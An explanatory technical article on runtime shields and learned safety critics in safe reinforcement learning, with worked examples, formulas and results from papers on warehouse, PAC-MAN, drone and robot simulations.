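# Runtime shields and adversarially trained risk estimators in safe reinforcement learning

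## What a runtime shield does and what it can promise

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. A runtime shield sits between the agent and its environment. It checks each action before execution, allows it if the estimated risk is acceptable, and otherwise blocks or replaces it. Control engineers call this a safety filter. Agents need a shield because they have to try actions whose consequences they don't yet know, and because even a fully trained agent may choose a harmful action.

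In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018) simulated a warehouse in which fork-lift trucks fetch packages from shelves and carry them to a shared exit. One truck learns its own controller, while the others follow movement patterns that the researchers estimated from observations in smaller layouts. Some corridors are too narrow for two trucks to pass, and traffic is densest near the exit. When the learning truck reaches a shielded crossing, the shield removes any move that would probably bring it face to face with another truck. The truck completed 16% of its training runs without a shield, 31% with a shield at the two crossings nearest the exit, and 71% with a shield at eight crossings. Some failures were to be expected even then, because the shield calculated risk only ten steps ahead, covered only some positions and allowed some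 risk by design.

### States, rewards and costs

Researchers usually model such a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step, the environment is in some state (here, the positions of all the trucks) and the agent takes an action (a turn into a corridor). The probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and the action. The agent receives a reward, a number that measures progress on the task. A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or a probability for each action. In a shielded system, the task policy is the one that learns to earn reward.

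A value function gives the total reward an agent can expect from a state $s$ onwards if it follows a policy $\pi$ for the rest of an episode, meaning one complete run of the task:

$$V_r^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\;s_0=s\Big]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A constrained MDP adds a cost $c(s,a)$, which measures harm, and a limit that the policy must respect. The same formula with $c$ in place of $r$ gives the expected total cost, $V_c^{\pi}$.

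### Three different safety requirements

"Never enter the forbidden zone", "enter it in at most one run in a hundred" and "keep the average time in it below a budget" are separate constraints, and a method that satisfies one may fail another. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven common formulations. The three below matter most for shields, where $U$ is the set of unsafe states.

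A hard constraint must hold at every step:

$$\Pr\nolimits_{\pi}[s_t\in U]=0\quad\text{for every } t$$

A probabilistic constraint limits the chance that an episode contains any violation at all:

$$\Pr\nolimits_{\pi}[s_t\in U\ \text{for some } t\le T]\le\delta$$

An average-cost constraint sets a budget for the expected total cost:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d$$

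Suppose a warehouse has a forbidden zone around a conveyor belt. Each step a truck takes inside the zone has a cost of 1, without discounting, and the budget is an average cost of 0.1 per run. Truck A enters the zone for one step in 10% of runs. Truck B enters it in 1% of runs but stays for ten steps. Both average exactly 0.1, so both comply, even though truck A enters the zone in ten times as many runs. A 1% limit on the probability of a violation per run would accept only truck B, and a hard constraint would reject both. If the operator raised the budget to 1, a truck that entered the zone for one step in every run would also comply.

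The two weaker constraints are linked in one direction because, as Wachi and colleagues note, the probability of at least one violation can never exceed the expected number of violations. A budget of 0.01 expected unsafe steps per run therefore enforces a 1% limit per episode, but it is stricter than necessary. Truck B, for example, meets the 1% limit but exceeds that budget tenfold. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) make the same point for robots in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*. A suitable cost function can imply a limit on the probability of violation, but the two formulations are not equivalent.

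The expected total cost equals the probability of a violation if the first violation has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, as a collision might, because the total is then either 0 or 1. With discounting, the two are no longer equal. At $\gamma=0.99$, a collision at step 200 adds only about 0.13 to the discounted cost, so a budget of 0.1 allows such a collision in almost three out of four runs.

Averages over time hide violations in a similar way. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) replaces a probabilistic constraint with an easier constraint on the average probability of being in a safe state, and notes that meeting the easier constraint is necessary but not sufficient for meeting the original. A truck that spends one step of every 100-step run in the forbidden zone is safe 99% of the time but commits a violation in every run.

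Cumulative limits suit harms that add up. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car, whose total energy use must stay within its battery charge until it reaches a charging station. Limiting the average energy use isn't enough, because a car that stays within its charge on average can still run out on some trips. Wachi and colleagues also list a formulation for this case, which requires the total to stay under the limit with probability 1.

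### Penalties, constrained optimisation and shields

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025), a review in *Communications of the ACM*, is the main recent overview of the field. It divides safe reinforcement learning into methods that reshape the reward, methods that add a separate cost, and shields. Four of the five authors also worked on the warehouse study, so the review was written by people who helped develop shielding, though it gives the drawbacks a fair amount of space.

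Reshaping the reward usually means adding a penalty for harm. In the warehouse simulation, the agent lost 500 points for a collision and 1 point for each step, and it earned a bonus of 500 for delivering all the packages. A collision near the end of a run therefore set the agent back roughly 1,000 points, including the missed bonus. This made a shortcut that saved 20 steps worth taking whenever it added less than 2 percentage points to the chance of a collision. A larger penalty lowers this threshold but doesn't remove it. Jansen and colleagues add that adjusted rewards can also have side effects and hide bugs.

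The unshielded truck's 16% completion rate is weak evidence against penalties in general. It was measured over 300 training runs, including exploration, with a simple controller that used five hand-picked features. In a drone simulation by Könighofer and colleagues, an agent with a penalty and no shield eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned about as much reward as the shielded agent. But it took far longer to learn and violated the safety rule many times while learning, whereas the shielded agent never violated it.

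Constrained optimisation keeps cost separate from reward. A common version maximises $V_r^{\pi}-\lambda V_c^{\pi}$, raising the weight $\lambda$ during training when the cost is over budget and lowering it when the cost is under. The designer therefore doesn't have to guess the right penalty. But the constraint applies to the policy's behaviour as a whole, and a policy can exceed the budget while it is still learning. Mestres and colleagues observe that the established methods generally offer no guarantee during training.

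Their own method narrows that gap. Each update stays as close as possible to the direction that most improves reward while keeping the policy within the constraint or close to it. The method can limit the probability of violation as well as average costs. They prove that, with high probability, any excess over the limit stays below a bound that shrinks with more trial runs and less biased estimates. They used the method to train policies for a humanoid robot and a small drone, although the implementation did not meet every assumption of the proof.

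A shield filters individual actions, both in training and after deployment, whatever policy proposes them. Its weakness, as Mestres and colleagues point out, is that it does not itself find a good policy under the constraint. It can also be combined with methods that do. Könighofer and colleagues suggest, for instance, that a shield can supply penalties for risky actions as well as block the worst ones.

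### Pre-shielding and post-shielding

A pre-shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions to choose from. With a post-shield, the agent chooses freely, and the shield then checks the chosen action and replaces it if the risk is too high.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a software tool for both designs. The tool first translates the agent's observation into a state of the shield's simplified model. A pre-shield then produces a mask, a list of yes-or-no values with one entry per action, which the learning algorithm must be able to accept. Some popular algorithms, including proximal policy optimisation and deep Q-learning, have versions that do. A post-shield needs no such support because it only overwrites the agent's output. However, this can distort learning, since the agent may credit its own proposal with a reward that the substitute action earned.

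The two designs can enforce the same restriction. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) show in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* how to convert each into the other. A pre-shield built from a post-shield lists exactly the choices that the post-shield would leave unchanged. A post-shield built from a pre-shield passes every choice on the list and replaces any other with a safe one. The designs differ in whether the agent or the shield selects the alternative to a blocked choice.

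### The four parts of a shield

Every shield needs a risk estimator, a risk threshold, a replacement rule and a fallback policy. Suppose the truck is at a crossing and the task policy proposes to drive straight on. The risk estimator gives that move, say, a 12% chance of collision within ten steps. The risk threshold is 5%, so the shield blocks the move. The replacement rule then selects another, perhaps the one the task policy ranks highest among the moves with a risk below 5%. If no such move exists, the fallback policy takes over and brakes or backs out of the crossing.

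Some shields do not search for an alternative action. In *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the basic post-shield replaces any action that fails verification with one from a controller already proven safe in the model. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from and needs a fallback policy only when that list is empty.

The 12% also depends on what the estimator assumes the truck will do next. A truck that drives straight on and then brakes hard runs a smaller risk than one that keeps its speed. This assumed behaviour after the action is called the continuation policy. Jansen and colleagues assumed the safest possible behaviour from the next step on, which gives the lowest risk figure the model allows.

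Other papers divide the shield differently. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) lists a monitor, an intervention scheme and a fallback policy, where the monitor covers both the estimate and the decision that an action is unsafe. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) has a monitor that outputs a continuous safety margin, and notes that most existing filters nevertheless make an all-or-nothing decision about whether to intervene. Treating the estimator and the threshold separately is helpful because a shield with accurate estimates can still have a badly chosen threshold, and correcting a threshold is different from correcting inaccurate estimates.

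### What a guarantee depends on

A shield can guarantee that an agent will never reach an unsafe state, during training or afterwards, but only if its model includes everything the environment might do and the agent starts in a state from which safety is still achievable. Könighofer and colleagues write that guarantees are "always relative to the world model". For example, a shield can keep a truck out of every state that the model labels a collision, but the truck could still hit a person in the aisle if the camera fails to recognise them or the model contains no people. When a learned risk estimator replaces the model, the guarantee depends on the estimator's errors instead.

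According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, a safety filter in practice also needs up-to-date state estimates with justified error bounds, corrective actions that the machine can carry out, and a fallback in case its own computation fails. Hazards that a shield cannot cover need other protection. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) proposes measuring the share of critical hazards that have a barrier independent of the learned policy, such as a safety-rated stop, a mechanical interlock or an independently evaluated filter.

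An absolute guarantee can also reduce performance considerably, because the shield must block any action with even a tiny chance of eventual harm. In a second drone simulation, Könighofer and colleagues added wind that had a 5% chance of pushing the drone off course. A shield that allowed no risk made the drone take a long detour around a building. Shields that allowed a 3% or 5% risk over the next 20 steps were more permissive, meaning that they left more of the agent's behaviour untouched, and they let the drone fly between the buildings. Agents under these shields learned faster and earned more reward than both the agent under the zero-risk shield and the agent without a shield.

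Once a shield allows some risk, its threshold for single actions no longer limits the risk of a whole episode. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of a four-step task with a total risk limit of 10%. At each step, the agent can take a safe action or one with a 10% chance of disaster. A shield that checks only whether the agent could still meet the limit by acting safely afterwards will approve the risky action every time. An agent that takes it at all four steps meets disaster with probability $1-0.9^4$, or about 34%.

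A shield that keeps track of past risks can avoid this, but Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can both guarantee a probabilistic limit and leave alone every policy that meets it. In their example, chance sends the agent left or right with equal probability, and the limit on reaching a bad state is 50%. A policy that fails only on the left or only on the right meets the limit, but one that fails on both sides is certain to fail. When the agent arrives on the left, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done on the right, so to rule out the policy that always fails, it has to interfere with at least one of the two acceptable ones. With hard constraints, a classical shield can guarantee within its model that the constraints are met and still leave alone every policy that meets them.

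## Building a shield from a model of the environment

If a designer can write down the safety rule and describe how the environment behaves, a program can work out in advance which actions a shield must block. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) showed how to do this for hard constraints.

In this example, small enough to work through by hand, a warehouse truck moves along a row of five cells with a wall at each end. Cells 3, 4 and 5 form a cold store, and the truck breaks down if it spends more than two consecutive steps there. At each step it can go left, stay or go right. The floor slopes down to the right, so when the truck drives right it may roll one cell further than intended.

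### From a written rule to a list of allowed actions

The designer first writes the rule in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators for time to the "and", "or" and "not" of ordinary logic. $\mathbf{X}$ means "at the next step" and $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every step from now on". If $c$ stands for "the truck is in the cold store", the rule is:

$$\mathbf{G}\,\neg\,(c\wedge\mathbf{X}c\wedge\mathbf{X}\mathbf{X}c)$$

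In words, the truck is never in the store for three steps in a row. The method works for safety rules, which a run can only break at a definite moment. "The truck must eventually deliver its package" is not a safety rule because the truck might still deliver the package, however late it is.

A standard algorithm then turns the formula into an automaton, a machine that reads the run step by step and records only what the rule depends on. For the truck, the automaton counts consecutive steps in the store, with states for 0, 1 and 2 and an error state for anything higher.

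The designer also supplies an abstraction, a simplified model that lists the possible outcomes of each action without their probabilities. It can leave out anything irrelevant to the rule, but it must include every outcome that can occur in the environment. In a driving simulation by Alshiekh and colleagues, the learning agent received the car's exact position and heading, while the shield received only information about which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. In the truck's abstraction, a move to the right covers one or two cells, and the other actions work as intended.

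The program next combines the automaton and the abstraction. Each combined state is a pair, so (3, 1) means the truck is in cell 3 and on its first step in the store. The program treats the result as a game between the agent and the environment. The agent picks actions, the environment picks any outcome the abstraction permits, and the agent loses if the automaton reaches its error state. The winning region is the set of states from which the agent can always keep the automaton out of its error state, whatever the environment does.

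To find the winning region, the program starts with every state except the error state. It deletes each state in which every action can lead outside the remaining set, and repeats this until no such state remains. For the truck, the first pass deletes (4, 2) and (5, 2), because a truck there has used up its two steps and can't leave the store in one move. The second pass deletes (5, 1), because going left from there leads to (4, 2) and the other two actions lead to (5, 2). The third pass deletes nothing. For instance, (4, 1) stays because a truck there can go left to (3, 2) and left again to cell 2.

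The shield then allows an action only if all its outcomes lie in the winning region:

| Cell, steps in store | Left | Stay | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| 2, 0 | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| 3, 1 | allowed | allowed | blocked |
| 4, 1 | allowed | blocked | blocked |
| 3, 2 | allowed | blocked | blocked |

The blocked move at (3, 1) would not immediately break the rule, since the truck would only be on its second step in the store. But the truck would then be in cell 4 or 5, where it could not avoid a third step in the store, which would break the rule. A shield that checked only the next step would allow the move.

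Deleting (5, 1) does not affect these moves, because a truck entering the store from cell 2 gets no further than cell 4. If the truck could roll up to two cells further than intended, a move right from cell 2 could end at (5, 1), so the shield would block it. The shield would still allow moves right from cell 1, which would end no further than cell 4.

### Why an action always remains, and when the shield blocks

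Alshiekh and colleagues prove that an agent that starts in the winning region and takes only the actions this shield allows will always have another allowed action, because every state in the region has at least one action that keeps the agent inside it whatever the environment does. This property, called realizability, is much harder to guarantee when a shield has to satisfy several constraints in a continuous space.

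The shield also provably blocks an action only when it must. For any blocked action, one can construct an environment that fits both the abstraction and everything observed so far, and in which the action leads to a violation with positive probability, whatever the agent does afterwards. A shield that has to be safe in every environment matching the abstraction therefore cannot allow the action.

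This second result is relative to the abstraction. If the designer allows for rolls of two extra cells but the truck never rolls more than one, the shield will unnecessarily block moves to the right from cell 2. It is more dangerous for the abstraction to rule out something the environment can do. Such behavior counts as a win for the agent in the game, because the shield only has to work in environments that match the abstraction. In one worked example, Alshiekh and colleagues merge all such cases into a single state in which every action wins, so the shield stops blocking anything once the environment has departed from the model.

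One example is a hot-water tank with a capacity of 100 litres. A controller opens and closes the inflow valve, and the tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second while the valve is open, and up to 1 litre per second flows out at any time. The combined game has 602 states. The shield prevents the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres, because up to 6 litres could flow in before the valve may close again. When the level is too low, the shield opens the valve until the tank holds at least 4 litres.

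Computing the tank's shield took less than a second, and the shields for grids of 81 and 135 cells took 2 and 0.6 seconds. Agents with shields obeyed the rules throughout training and tended to learn faster than unshielded agents in the grid, driving and tank tasks. In Seaquest, a submarine video game, the shield enforced its two rules without changing the agent's performance. These were all small problems, and in the grids the abstraction was an exact copy of the environment. The game can have as many states as the size of the automaton multiplied by the size of the abstraction, so each additional rule or detail can make it much larger.

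### Adding probabilities

This kind of game treats rare and common outcomes alike, so it could have no winning states in a warehouse where any other truck might turn into any corridor. Jansen and colleagues therefore estimate how likely each outcome is and calculate the probability of a violation.

They begin with the other agents: the fork-lift trucks in the warehouse, or the ghosts in the arcade game PAC-MAN. The paper calls them adversaries, but their behaviour is fixed, and they do not learn to cause failures. The researchers observe each one in small layouts and count which way it goes from each position. They keep separate counts for different zones in which the learning agent might be, such as near and to the north, or far away and to the south. The model's probability for each move is its share of the counts:

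$$B(v'\mid v,z)=\frac{n(v\to v',z)}{\sum_{w}n(v\to w,z)}$$

Here $n(v\to v',z)$ is the number of times the other agent moved from $v$ to $v'$ while the learning agent was in zone $z$. If a truck at a crossing turned left in 30 of the 40 cases recorded for a zone, the estimated probability of that turn is 75% for that zone. Using zones instead of exact positions reduces the data needed and lets the researchers reuse the model in other layouts.

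They then build an MDP that contains only the position of every agent and whose turn it is, since only these matter for safety. It leaves out which packages or dots remain, because these affect the reward but not the chance of a collision. Each dot is either present or eaten, so every dot left out halves the number of states. For one PAC-MAN maze, this reduces the model from about $10^{50}$ to about $10^{12}$ states.

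A model checker, a program that computes exact properties of a model, works out the risk of every action. Let $p_k(s)$ be the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state within $k$ steps of state $s$, and let $\rho_k(s,a)$ be the same probability if the agent takes action $a$ first:

$$\rho_k(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,p_{k-1}(s'),\qquad p_k(s)=\min_{a}\rho_k(s,a)$$

Unsafe states have $p_k(s)=1$ for every $k$, and all other states have $p_0(s)=0$. The calculation starts from these values and increases $k$ one step at a time until it reaches the chosen horizon.

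Suppose a truck drives straight on at a crossing. It has a 90% chance of entering an empty corridor, where its remaining risk of collision is 2%, and a 10% chance of meeting another truck. If it meets one, it can reverse, with a 30% risk of collision, or carry on, with an 80% risk. The calculation assumes that it reverses, so the calculated risk of driving straight on is $0.9\times0.02+0.1\times0.3$, or 4.8%. If the truck would carry on instead, the true risk is 9.8%.

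Jansen and colleagues also consider assuming that the agent's later choices are the worst possible instead of the best. A limit on the resulting risk would hold whatever the agent did next, but it could restrict the agent too much and leave some states with no acceptable action.

Even the reduced model is too large to check all at once, so the researchers take several shortcuts:

- They look only ten steps ahead. Over an unlimited run the probability of a violation is often 1, and errors in the behaviour models build up as the horizon grows.
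- They handle each state separately and ignore any agent too far away to arrive within ten steps.
- They calculate the risk from each of the other agents separately and then combine the results. Independent collision risks of 5% and 10%, for example, give a total of $1-0.95\times0.9$, or 14.5%.

The last shortcut can underestimate the risk, because each separate figure is calculated for the best escape from one ghost, and that escape may lead towards another.

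The PAC-MAN results cover 300 training episodes for each maze. A win means eating all the dots without being caught.

| Maze size, ghosts | Time to build shield | Average score without → with shield | Wins without → with shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9×7, 1 ghost | 10 minutes | −360 → 535 | 4% → 84% |
| 17×6, 2 ghosts | 18 minutes | −196 → 254 | 4% → 40% |
| 17×10, 3 ghosts | 1 hour | −221 → −41 | 1% → 7% |
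| 27×25, 4 ghosts | 5.5 hours | −129 → 340 | 0% → 0% |

The shield raised the score in every maze, but with three or four ghosts the agent rarely or never won. Jansen and colleagues explain that a ten-step horizon is too short to keep the agent from being surrounded. In the largest maze, the agent survived long enough to collect many dots but never finished. The learning agent was a simple controller, as in the warehouse, and used only three hand-picked features, so a stronger agent might have gained less from the shield.

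In the warehouse, the average score rose from −186 without a shield to −28 with two shielded crossings and 420 with eight. Shielding even more positions made little difference.

The result is a table with one risk figure for each action in each state covered, and the shield can look up these figures while the agent runs.

### When the probabilities are uncertain

A table of risks is only as accurate as the probabilities used to calculate it. If a truck has never slipped in ten trials, the simple estimate of its chance of slipping is zero, although the true chance could be considerable. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces each estimate with an interval that probably contains the true value. After ten trials without a slip, the 95% interval for that single probability extends up to 31%, and after 1,000 it extends only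 to about 0.4%. The intervals must be wider for all of them to be correct at once with 95% confidence.

The calculation then assumes the worst probabilities within the intervals. If $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ is the set of probability distributions that fit the intervals for action $a$ in state $s$, the lowest achievable risk in a state that is still safe becomes:

$$p(s)=\min_{a}\;\max_{\mu\in\mathcal{P}(s,a)}\;\sum_{s'}\mu(s')\,p(s')$$

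This is a game again, but here the environment picks probabilities from a limited range instead of picking outcomes freely.

The shield also keeps a running budget for the probability of a violation. With each action, the agent assigns a budget to each possible next state. The worst-case average of these budgets must not exceed the current budget, and no state may receive less than its lowest achievable risk. For example, with a 10% budget and two equally likely next states, the agent could assign 15% to one and 5% to the other.

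These statements supply the information missing from Heck and colleagues' example, where chance sends the agent left or right and the limit on failure is 50%. A policy that fails only on the left can assign 100% to the left and 0% to the right, which averages to the 50% limit. A policy that fails on both sides needs 100% for each, so the shield rejects it. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy that keeps to its budget meets the limit under the worst model in the set. Under further assumptions, the best of these policies also earns almost as much reward as the best safe policy.

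The researchers took between 10 and 20,000 samples of each action in each state of three simulated environments, including a version of PAC-MAN. Shields built from simple estimates often missed the required level of safety when there were few or moderately many samples. The robust shields met it, but agents using them earned less reward until more data was available. In a slippery version of PAC-MAN, too few samples made the intervals so wide that the researchers could not build a robust shield. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, too few to measure a violation rate of a few per cent, so the evidence for the method's safety comes mainly from the proofs.

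Sampling every action in every state is possible in a simulator, but on a real machine it would mean trying dangerous actions. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) instead collect the data while the agent learns its task. They assume the designer knows which outcomes each action can have but not how likely they are. The program counts the outcomes, updates its probability intervals every 1,000 episodes and recomputes the shield.

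The designer can base the shield on either end of a probability interval. Suppose the probability that an action leads to an unsafe state lies between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A robust shield uses the upper figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses the lower figure and allows it.

At first, a robust shield rates almost everything as dangerous, because it treats an untested action like one that has often ended badly. The agent might then never collect the data needed to show that the untested action is safe. To prevent this, Brorholt and colleagues let the agent ignore the shield and take a random action at 5% of steps. This helped in two of their five environments, where agents restricted to shielded exploration missed better routes. However, these random actions mean that the shield cannot guarantee safety during training. Their default method for estimating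 the intervals also gives no statistical guarantee for a limited amount of data.

They repeated each experiment 100 times. In one environment, the agent earns rewards for visiting checkpoints near a gravity well that may drag it in. The results for the final policies show how much reward the shield cost:

| Shield | Average reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.4 | 99.2% |
| Built from the true probabilities | 19.9 | 4.5% |
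| Recomputed during learning | 8.3 | 3.9% |

The robust shield's caution didn't always make the policy safer. In a simulation of two aircraft avoiding a collision, 8.3% of the final policy's episodes were unsafe. The agent had found an imperfect route early and used it often, so its intervals became narrow. The shield then rated that route safer than routes with less data and kept the agent on it, even though a safer one may have existed.

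The shield's horizon also affected safety. In another environment, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but riskier one, both 100 steps long. When the shield looked up to 75 steps ahead, it let the agent take the risky road, and 40.1% of episodes were unsafe. When it looked 100 steps ahead, the agent took the safe road and no episodes were unsafe.

### Building a shield with current software

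Until recently, researchers who wanted such a shield had to connect a model checker to their learning code by hand. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* presents TempestPy, a library for the programming language Python, together with MiniGridSafe, a set of small grid environments with slippery floors and moving opponents. In these environments, building a shield takes three steps:

1. A single command writes out a model of the environment in PRISM, a language for describing probabilistic systems.
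2. The library computes the risk of every action from this model and a safety query. The query `Pmin=? [F<=15 "unsafe"]`, for example, asks for the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps. The user then sets a threshold, such as 0.05.
3. The user wraps the environment in the shield and trains the agent with a standard algorithm.

In one demonstration, the agent crosses slippery tiles beside lava and has a 10% chance of slipping north or south, depending on the tile. The researchers trained agents with shields set to risk thresholds of 1% and 0.1%, and an agent without a shield, and averaged five runs for each. Agents with either shield earned high rewards early in training and rarely slipped into the lava. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward too, but it kept falling into the lava throughout training.

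In the second demonstration, an opponent patrols the grid and catches the agent if they meet. The library models the opponent as making the worst possible moves, as in the game of Alshiekh and colleagues, and the threshold is zero. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded agent never learned to avoid the opponent reliably.

For environments outside MiniGridSafe, the user still has to write the PRISM model and a function that matches the agent's observations to the model's states. The library also stores every state individually, which limits it to small models.

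### Shields built from written policies

*SHIELDAGENT* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) applies temporal-logic rules to language-model agents that operate websites. GPT-4o extracts rules from documents such as the EU AI Act or a company handbook and writes them in LTL, and human experts may then correct them. When the agent proposes an action, other models and software tools decide whether each statement in the relevant rules is true, for example whether the user has agreed to a deletion. A program checks the rules against these answers, and the shield combines the results using weights learned from examples of safe and unsafe actions. On a benchmark introduced in the same paper, the system identified 90.1% of the rules that agents had broken and wrongly flagged 4.8% of safe cases. The logical check is exact, but its assurance depends on GPT-4o having translated the policy correctly and on the models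 having judged the facts correctly. The learned weights can also let through an action that breaks a rule. Because the system has no model of how the website will respond, it cannot compute a winning region and so cannot prove that a safe action will still be available at the next step.

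## Training a risk estimator from experience

All the methods above start from a model of the environment, but for many machines nobody can write a model that is both accurate and small enough to check. Whether a four-legged robot falls depends on its joint angles, its speed and the friction under each foot, and a robot arm guided by a camera receives images instead of exact positions. A fall, however, is easy to detect once it has happened. In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) therefore record the agent's failures and train a neural network to predict them. Researchers call such a network a safety critic, and a shield can use its output in place of the table of risks that a model checker would compute.

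### The safety-critic equation

The designer gives every failure state a cost of 1 and every other state a cost of 0, and ends the episode at the first failure. The safety critic estimates the expected discounted cost if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$ afterwards:

$$Q_c^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^{k}c(s_{t+k})\;\Big|\;s_t=s,\,a_t=a\Big]$$

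If $s$ is itself a failure, the sum is 1 and the episode is over. Otherwise the first term is 0, and the remaining terms equal $\gamma$ times the same quantity one step later. This gives a Bellman equation, which defines the value at one step through the value at the next:

$$Q_c^{\pi}(s,a)=c(s)+(1-c(s))\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s',\,a'\sim\pi}\big[Q_c^{\pi}(s',a')\big]$$

The right-hand side contains an average over next states, but the program doesn't need their probabilities. Each recorded transition, consisting of a state, an action, the next state and the cost, is a sample from that average. For each transition the program picks a next action $a'$ from $\pi$ and computes a target:

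$$y=c(s)+(1-c(s))\,\gamma\,\bar{Q}(s',a')$$

It then adjusts the network to reduce the squared error $(Q(s,a)-y)^2$. Here $\bar{Q}$ is a delayed copy of the critic, which keeps the target from shifting at every adjustment.

Repeated updates pass the failure signal back to earlier moves. With $\gamma=0.9$, a move that leads straight into a collision scores 0.9, and a move that makes this collision unavoidable one step later scores 0.81. If an earlier move leads to that situation half the time and to complete safety otherwise, it scores $0.9\times0.5\times0.81$, or about 0.36. A classifier trained only to predict failures at the next step would score the earlier move zero.

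### What discounting does to the score

With $\gamma=1$, the critic's target is the probability that the agent will ever fail, as Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) note in *Recovery RL*. With a smaller $\gamma$, a failure that is certain to happen in $k$ steps scores only $\gamma^k$:

| Steps until a certain failure | Score at $\gamma=0.9$ | Score at $\gamma=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
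| 5 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.37 |

The true probability of failure is 100% in every row. At $\gamma=0.9$, a crash that is certain to happen in 20 steps scores about the same as a 14% chance of a crash at the next step, and a shield with a threshold of 0.2 would allow both. The score is the probability of failing before the episode stops only if the episode also has a $1-\gamma$ chance of stopping at random after each step. At $\gamma=0.9$, such an episode would last about ten steps on average.

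The discount factor and the threshold determine how early the shield can react. Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned both for each task, with discount factors between 0.5 and 0.85 and thresholds between 0.05 and 0.35. In one maze they used 0.5 and 0.15, so the risk score for a certain collision exceeded the threshold only when the collision was at most two steps away. In their other tasks the limit was between three and eight steps. That may be enough for a slow robot arm, but not for a loaded truck that needs ten steps to brake. Raising the discount factor gives an earlier warning, but they found that if it was too high, the critic gave high scores to positions so far from the walls that it no longer separated safe positions from unsafe ones.

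### Which behaviour follows the action

The equation also depends on $\pi$, the continuation policy. Suppose a truck proposes to drive up to the edge of a loading dock. From there, the best fallback policy would back away with a 1% risk of slipping off. The task policy is still learning and would go over the edge 6% of the time. An adversary in control of the truck would simply drive off. Leaving discounting aside, the same move then has three different risks:

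| Behaviour after the move | Term for the next step | Risk of the move |
|---|---|---|
| Best available fallback | $\min_{a'}Q(s',a')$ | 1% |
| Task policy | $\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}[Q(s',a')]$ | 6% |
| Adversary | $\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$ | 100% |

A shield with a 5% threshold would allow the move only under the first assumption. The shield of Jansen and colleagues relies on the same assumption, which holds only if the agent has a fallback policy that good and the shield hands over control in time. The second figure is the risk if the agent keeps following its task policy, so it goes out of date whenever that policy changes. The third is the worst-case risk, which Jansen and colleagues thought could restrict the agent too much, but it stays valid when the task policy changes.

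The shield also filters the task policy's later actions, so Srinivasan and colleagues estimate risk under the shielded task policy. They point out that a critic trained on all of the agent's past experience would overestimate risk. Early in training the agent acts almost at random, so even a cautious action gets a high risk estimate because reckless ones followed it. Their approach is circular, because the critic determines which actions the shield allows and those actions become the critic's training data. They therefore update the critic and the policy in turn. Thananjeyan and colleagues likewise judge each action by what would follow under the task policy and the fallback policy combined.

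### Three early methods and where their failures came from

Training a critic requires examples of failure. Safety Q-Functions for RL (SQRL), the method of Srinivasan and colleagues, collects them in a practice environment where failures do little harm, such as a simulator. The agent learns an easier version of its task there, while SQRL trains the critic with the squared error given above. To find the boundary between safe and unsafe actions, the agent favours actions that the critic scores just below the threshold. It then learns the real task behind a shield, which samples several actions from the task policy, discards those above the threshold and picks one of the rest, favouring those to which the policy gives higher probability. If every sampled action is above the threshold, the shield takes the one with the lowest score.

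In one simulation, a four-legged robot practised at 0.3 metres per second and then learned to run at 0.4. It fell about 5% of the time while learning the faster gait, about a third as often as an agent without the critic. In another, a robot hand had to turn a cube without dropping it. SQRL dropped the cube less often than any other method tested, but the agent without a critic became better at turning it. Srinivasan and colleagues also prove that every policy the agent tries while learning the real task respects the threshold. The proof relies on three assumptions that are not guaranteed for a trained network: the critic is exactly right, the practice data cover everything the agent will meet later, and every safe state offers a safe action.

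Recovery RL collects deliberate failures before the agent starts its task. A simple script steers the robot into the nearest obstacle, or adds noise to an arm's movements near a group of blocks so that some are likely to topple. For the task of lifting out one block without toppling the others, this produced 20,000 transitions, 363 of them with a violation. The loss is again the squared error, but the program trains two critics and uses the higher score. When a proposed action's score exceeds the threshold, a separate fallback policy trained to minimize that score takes over. The critics and the fallback policy continue to learn while the agent works on its task.

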